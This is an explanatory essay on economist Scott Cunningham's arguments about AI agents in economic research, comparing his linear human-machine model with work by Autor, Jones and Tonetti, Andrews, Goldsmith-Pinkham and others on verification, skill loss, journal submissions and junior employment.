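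The economist Joshua Gans doubts that journals will be overwhelmed. After a year of trying to speed up his own research with AI, he thinks that good papers still need human judgment about which ideas to pursue and that experienced readers can quickly tell when it is missing. He expects journals to raise their standards, so that a publishable paper takes as long as ever to produce. He also expects demand for routine papers to fall, because anyone with a question can ask an AI instead of searching for an existing study.

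Later evidence supports Gans on quality. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, built a system that turned a short prompt into a 65-page paper in about six hours. He judged the paper too weak for a mid-level journal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Weak papers can still clog a journal because someone has to reject them. Gans thinks AI can help editors do that, and Cunningham has also proposed AI screening. They disagree about how well editors will be able to sort the papers.

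Cunningham also suggests higher submission fees. A July 2026 census by the economist Johan Fourie found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge a fee, including 68 percent of the top 50 but only 2 percent of the bottom 50. In Fourie's model, a fee may not save much refereeing because an author whose paper fails at one journal usually sends it to the next, which needs its own referees. The fee reduces the total work only if authors give up sooner or choose journals that ask for fewer reports.

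Cunningham expects editors tired by the flood of submissions to rely more on an author's reputation and university, which may be the greatest danger for a new PhD. Students from less famous departments would lose most, even if agents had helped them write better papers. A long list of working papers might not help either, since he thinks employers could come to see it as the mark of a paper mill. Hiding the use of AI is also risky. Elsevier and Wiley together own about 61 percent of economics journals by the estimates he cites, so breaking one publisher's disclosure rules could shut an author out of much of the market.

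### Managers, individual contributors and "button pushers"

Technology companies divide their economists into managers and individual contributors, who do the analysis themselves. In *Claude Code 56*, Cunningham applies this distinction to academics too, treating heads of large labs as managers. He counts himself among the individual contributors, having never had money for research assistants.

An AI agent gives people like Cunningham something close to a staff. That could narrow the gap between a lone professor and a well-funded lab, which may be the most hopeful part of his argument for academics outside the richest universities. It also turns people who have never done the work into managers. Cunningham doesn't treat the old career ladder as the only way to acquire skill, and he can imagine a young cook using an AI subscription to learn what once took years in famous kitchens. But if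 employers stop paying juniors to do routine analysis, students will have to find another way to practice it.

In May 2026, after giving four talks on AI in two weeks, Cunningham described the "Luddite" anxiety he saw around automated research. He used the word in its historical sense, to mean moral opposition to machines that take people's jobs. He asked what a PhD is for, and whether employers are overpaying "button pushers", if AI can do research from start to finish.

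He left those questions open and discussed how to demonstrate AI to a worried audience. At the Harvard Kennedy School, he showed the audience an empty folder, typed one prompt and began his talk. While he spoke, Claude Code read a published paper about college roommates and drinking and built a slide deck from it. He thinks this worked better than having an agent write a paper, because the audience could judge the slides from their seats and still saw a person giving the talk. The demonstration may make people more willing to try agents, but it doesn't show whether their jobs are safe.

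Cunningham's argument about verification suggests that an economist's higher pay is justified only by the errors they catch that a cheaper worker or an agent would miss. Suppose an employer can hire an economist with a PhD for $120,000 or an analyst without one for $70,000, and both use the same agent. If the economist catches ten more serious errors a year, the extra $50,000 is worth paying only if those errors would have cost the employer more than $5,000 each on average. If the analyst or another agent can catch the same errors, the economist is overpaid.

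In these essays, Cunningham doesn't forecast how many analysts will have jobs, what they will earn or what will happen to total employment. He was similarly cautious about AI replacing professors in the 2024 podcast. His framework leaves these outcomes open because they depend on how much more analysis people want once it is cheap.

Furman estimates that about 10 people with AI could now do much of the analytical work of the Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 staff when he ran it. He was describing what AI can do, not proposing cuts, and he considers meetings, testimony and persuasion harder to automate. If 10 people could do the work of 35, the council would need three and a half times as much analysis to keep all 35 busy. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, told Axios that demand for economists rose in two federal offices after he built AI tools for them, according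 to EconoTimes. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared.

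## How do Cunningham's views compare with those of other economists?

Cunningham borrows openly from other writers. He taught Daron Acemoglu's theory of automation to undergraduates, cites David Autor on skills that people can't put into words, and uses the physicist William Shockley's model of scientific output. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale wrote a commentary for his newsletter, and Lynne Kiesling names him among the writers on AI she largely agrees with. Charles Jones, Christopher Tonetti, Isaiah Andrews and Tom Cunningham (a different economist, at METR) were not responding to Scott Cunningham's model, so comparing their work with his is a matter of interpretation.

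### Does AI replace human work or make it more valuable?

In *A Primer on Acemoglu, AI and Automation* (February 2025), ten months before he published the linear model of human and machine time, Cunningham explained that a technology can make workers more productive on average and still reduce the demand for them. He distinguished average productivity, which is output per hour worked, from marginal productivity, which is the output one more hour adds and which employers' demand for labor depends on. His example, taken from Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, was the handloom weavers who lost their work to power looms.

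The linear model has the same implication. Suppose a person makes one unit an hour and a machine makes four, at a cost of $2 an hour. Ten human hours alone yield 10 units, and adding ten machine hours raises the total to 50, so output per human hour rises from 1 to 5. But an eleventh human hour still adds only one unit, which the machine could make for $0.50, so an employer who cared only about cost would pay no more than $0.50 for that hour.

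In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) gave his MIT students the extreme version of this result. He asked whether anyone would miss us if we all stayed home from work. We would be missed as long as some tasks need people, and an hour of labor becomes more valuable as machines raise total output. Once machines can do every task, labor is "merely an additive term", and an hour of it is worth only as much as the computing it replaces.

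Autor's two cases match Cunningham's production functions before and after AI. On the pre-AI curve, Q = 2√(HM), with 10 human hours and 250 machine hours, another human hour adds about 5 units. With 1,000 machine hours, it adds about 10. On the post-AI straight line, another human hour always adds the same amount. However, Autor's equation describes a whole economy, while Cunningham's describes a single piece of work.

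Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine substitution and complementarity in one model. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Cunningham writes this condition as r/b < w/a. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is below one, so no amount of one task can make up for the absence of another. They call such tasks "weak links."

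Suppose writing code and checking it each account for half the cost of a research project, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Ten times as much code with the same amount of checking raises output by 82 percent, and unlimited code only doubles it. At this elasticity, making a share s of costs free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Autor applies this result in his slides to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive AI in software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. If code were 90 percent of a research project's cost, unlimited code would multiply the project's output by ten. Weak links may therefore limit the gains from AI much more for the whole economy than for a researcher who spends most of her day coding.

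Automation can still have a large effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The gain came from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do. The figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks had been automated, a step they call heroic. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI follows historical patterns. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060.

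How income is split between labor and capital also depends on the last tasks to resist automation. According to Pablo Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI*, labor's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do everything, while capital's share falls to zero if some tasks always need people. If checking were one of those tasks, the people who could do it would be in a very strong position, though they might not be economists.

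According to Personal Learnings, Goldsmith-Pinkham uses the O-ring production function to describe research. The economist Michael Kremer named it after the rubber seal that failed in the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this function, the quality of the final product is the quality of every stage multiplied together, so one bad stage can ruin the rest.

If a paper has five stages, each of quality 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the result is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Improving the last stage, checking, to 0.99 adds 0.06. If agents have already brought the other four stages to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.09, about 50% more. But the gain is the same whether a person or an agent does the checking.

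Cunningham also used a multiplicative model in May 2026, drawing on Shockley's account of why some scientists publish so much more than others. Shockley modeled a scientist's output as the product of eight abilities, including finding a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and writing it up. A scientist who is 50 percent better than another at all eight is about 26 times as productive. If AI agents made everyone equally good at four of them, the ratio would fall to about 5.

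In Shockley's model, someone who cannot find a problem produces nothing, however good the machine is at the rest. That conflicts with the linear model if both describe the same thing. The two are compatible if the linear relationship applies only within a single task, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

In Shockley's formula, doubling one ability always doubles output, so there is no limit to what that ability can contribute. There is a limit with weak links and in the O-ring model. In the O-ring model, no stage can be better than perfect, so four perfect stages and one at 0.9 give 0.9. A limit seems to describe checking better, since producing more tables doesn't make up for not knowing whether any of them is right.

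### How much does a faster task raise output?

In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Tom Cunningham (2026) worked out how much a person gains when AI speeds up only part of a job. If tasks that took a share s of working time become β times faster, output rises by a factor of at least 1/((1 − s) + s/β) and at most β.

For example, suppose someone splits an eight-hour day evenly between two tasks, and one becomes four times faster. If the job needs both tasks in fixed proportions, the same work now takes five hours, one on the faster task and four on the other, so output over a full day is 1.6 times as high. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, the person drops the slower one and output quadruples.

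The substitutes here are two tasks, whereas for Scott Cunningham they are a person and a machine doing the same task. A researcher who has to check every table is near the lower bound. Even if an agent made the tables without any human time, her output would only double, because checking would still take half the time that the whole job used to take.

Tom Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks people would otherwise skip. He gets 16 hours of work done in an eight-hour day, but the extra work includes literature reviews and charts that weren't worth his time before, so he doesn't count his productivity as doubled. Scott Cunningham's "new work" is the same kind of work.

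This also makes surveys of AI use hard to interpret. The table shows Tom Cunningham's estimates of how much output rises when AI makes some tasks five times faster. Those tasks take up 10 percent of a person's time, measured either before or after the person starts using AI.

| Relation between the faster tasks and other tasks | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | 8.7% | 40% |
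| Elasticity of 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Substitutes (elasticity of 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

If the tasks are substitutes, someone who mistakes today's 10 percent for the old share will report a 40 percent gain when the true gain is 8.7 percent. Economists can avoid this mistake by asking how people spent their time before and after.

### Which skills keep their value?

Cunningham compares researchers with chefs in *Claude Code 56*, drawing on what he calls, following Autor, the Polanyi paradox. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Ordinary software follows explicit rules, so it could not take over work that depended on this tacit knowledge.

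AI weakens that protection because it learns from examples. Cunningham made the same point in January 2026, when he drew on Autor to argue that language models had learned the unwritten rules of good slide design from the slides in their training data, according to Personal Learnings. Tacit knowledge alone therefore can't explain why people should remain better at checking. An agent may also learn to recognize a strange regression table if it sees enough of them. It is more likely to struggle when it has few examples to learn from, such as with a data set that has its own undocumented history.

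In April, Andrews (2026) published *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, advice he had written for his doctoral students. He considered three cases. If models come to do all intellectual work better than people, skills acquired now will bring little return, so this case shouldn't influence which skills a student learns. If models become excellent at coding, writing and proofs but stay weak at taste, judgment and choosing problems, skill in the last three will be well rewarded. He found the third case, in which progress soon levels off, implausible, but thought that even then students who failed to master the tools would be at a major disadvantage.

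Andrews agrees with Cunningham on two points. He considers checking a model's output a core skill, because its mistakes can look plausible to anyone but an expert. He also argues that hiring and tenure standards will rise with everyone's productivity, so a student who ignores AI will be worse off than if it had never existed. But any advice to invest in judgment has a serious gap, because if Andrews's first case comes true, neither early adoption nor careful practice will preserve the value of an economist's skills.

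Goldsmith-Pinkham also expects judgment to gain value. In *Research in the Time of AI* (2026), he argued that coding and data cleaning were losing value, while knowledge of institutions and a sense of which research designs are credible were gaining it. In *New tools for research in the age of AI* (2026), presented at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting that summer, he used the term "verification debt" for the unchecked work that builds up when researchers delegate. His rule is to delegate most where checking is easy and to work alongside the agent where it is hard. Acemoglu makes a similar distinction across the economy between tasks with an objective test of success and tasks that require judgment in context, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the evidence.

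In his talk, Goldsmith-Pinkham used AI to extend a 2017 mortgage study to recent data in about three hours. He thought this was easy because the model was following existing work, and that finding new questions was still much harder. He therefore doesn't expect the number of papers to rise sharply, a view closer to Gans's than to Cunningham's. He thinks the scarcity of good ideas and credible ways to test them limits research more than the work of producing a manuscript does.

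Kiesling, in *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*, treats AI as a change in relative prices. Routine analysis gets cheaper, so judgment about what to study becomes more valuable. She thinks the era of causal inference rewarded narrow questions that suited the available methods and data. AI could make it easier to study contracts, archives and the inner workings of organizations, where evidence is messy, and routine causal inference would then be less valuable. Causal inference is Cunningham's field, so his expertise includes some of the skills she expects to earn a smaller premium.

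Kiesling shares Cunningham's worry about training. Andrews points out that AI can do some of the work of research assistants, and Goldsmith-Pinkham says everyone now has a very good research assistant at low cost. But students have traditionally learned to do research through those small tasks. Kiesling fears that the profession will produce more today but lose one of the ways its members develop judgment. This is Cunningham's argument about human capital, applied to a whole profession.

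These economists may be too confident that judgment will stay scarce. Kiesling herself cites work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan suggesting that algorithms can help generate theories and choose between them. Autor warns that people don't always have something to add, and that any advantage they do have may be temporary. His slides include an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang with 453 professionals, in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. Graders scored the work of people who used ChatGPT no higher than its unedited output, so they detected no benefit from human editing. However, those tasks didn't depend on precise facts, and a quick edit is a much weaker test of human judgment than an expert audit of a regression.

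### Who gains from an agent, and who loses skill?

Autor's slides also cover a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs that complicates Cunningham's claim that novices gain the most from AI. In the model, less knowledgeable workers pass difficult problems to more knowledgeable ones. AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it gives them inexpensive expert advice. AI that works on its own competes with those workers and helps the most knowledgeable, who can apply their expertise to the work of many machines.

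The support-worker and consultant studies that Cunningham cites tested AI that gave people suggestions, whereas Claude Code can work on its own. If Ide and Talamàs are right, a professor may gain more from Claude Code than a graduate student would, which is the reverse of what Cunningham infers. Autor calls their model elegant but "profoundly reductive", so it is better treated as a reason to doubt Cunningham's inference than as a forecast.

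There is some direct evidence of skill loss. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 percent in the three months after. Cunningham's theory predicts this kind of decline, and here it happened quickly to experts. But Autor notes that the study had no comparison group and no independent count of how many patients had growths, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

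The way AI presents its answers can also affect learning. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. For some of them, an AI explained why its choice was better than the one they would probably have made. These people did better on a later test without AI than people who had never had its help. Explanations that only listed reasons for the AI's choice did not produce this improvement. Using AI therefore does not necessarily cause skill loss, although results from a short task may not apply to research training, which takes years.

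### What has happened to employment?

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the American payroll company ADP. In the November 2025 version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest that AI replaces formal knowledge more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

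Autor showed his students their charts alongside job-posting data from Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, plotted against the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Rates began rising sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs could explain some of the weakness in hiring, particularly if the occupations most exposed to AI are also sensitive to interest rates.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time with chatbots, but the estimates ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent.

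Both findings could be right. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 16 percent fall in their number reduces its total employment by only 1.6 percent. Employers may also hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. The studies also cover different countries and periods and use different measures. A 2026 assessment from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found the evidence inconclusive, and Autor described current conclusions about job displacement as controversial.

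None of these studies tests Cunningham's claims directly. The Danish data cover chatbots, the American records end at about the time he started using Claude Code, and neither study isolates research economists. A fall in junior hiring would fit more than one of his ideas. Employers might need fewer beginners because agents do their tasks, as in the linear model, or they might prefer experienced workers because they are better at checking agents' work.

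Economists can't detect the danger zone from employment records either, because someone can lose skill while keeping a job and a salary. Testing for it would require measuring how well the same researchers work without AI before and after they adopt agents, and comparing them with researchers who haven't adopted agents.
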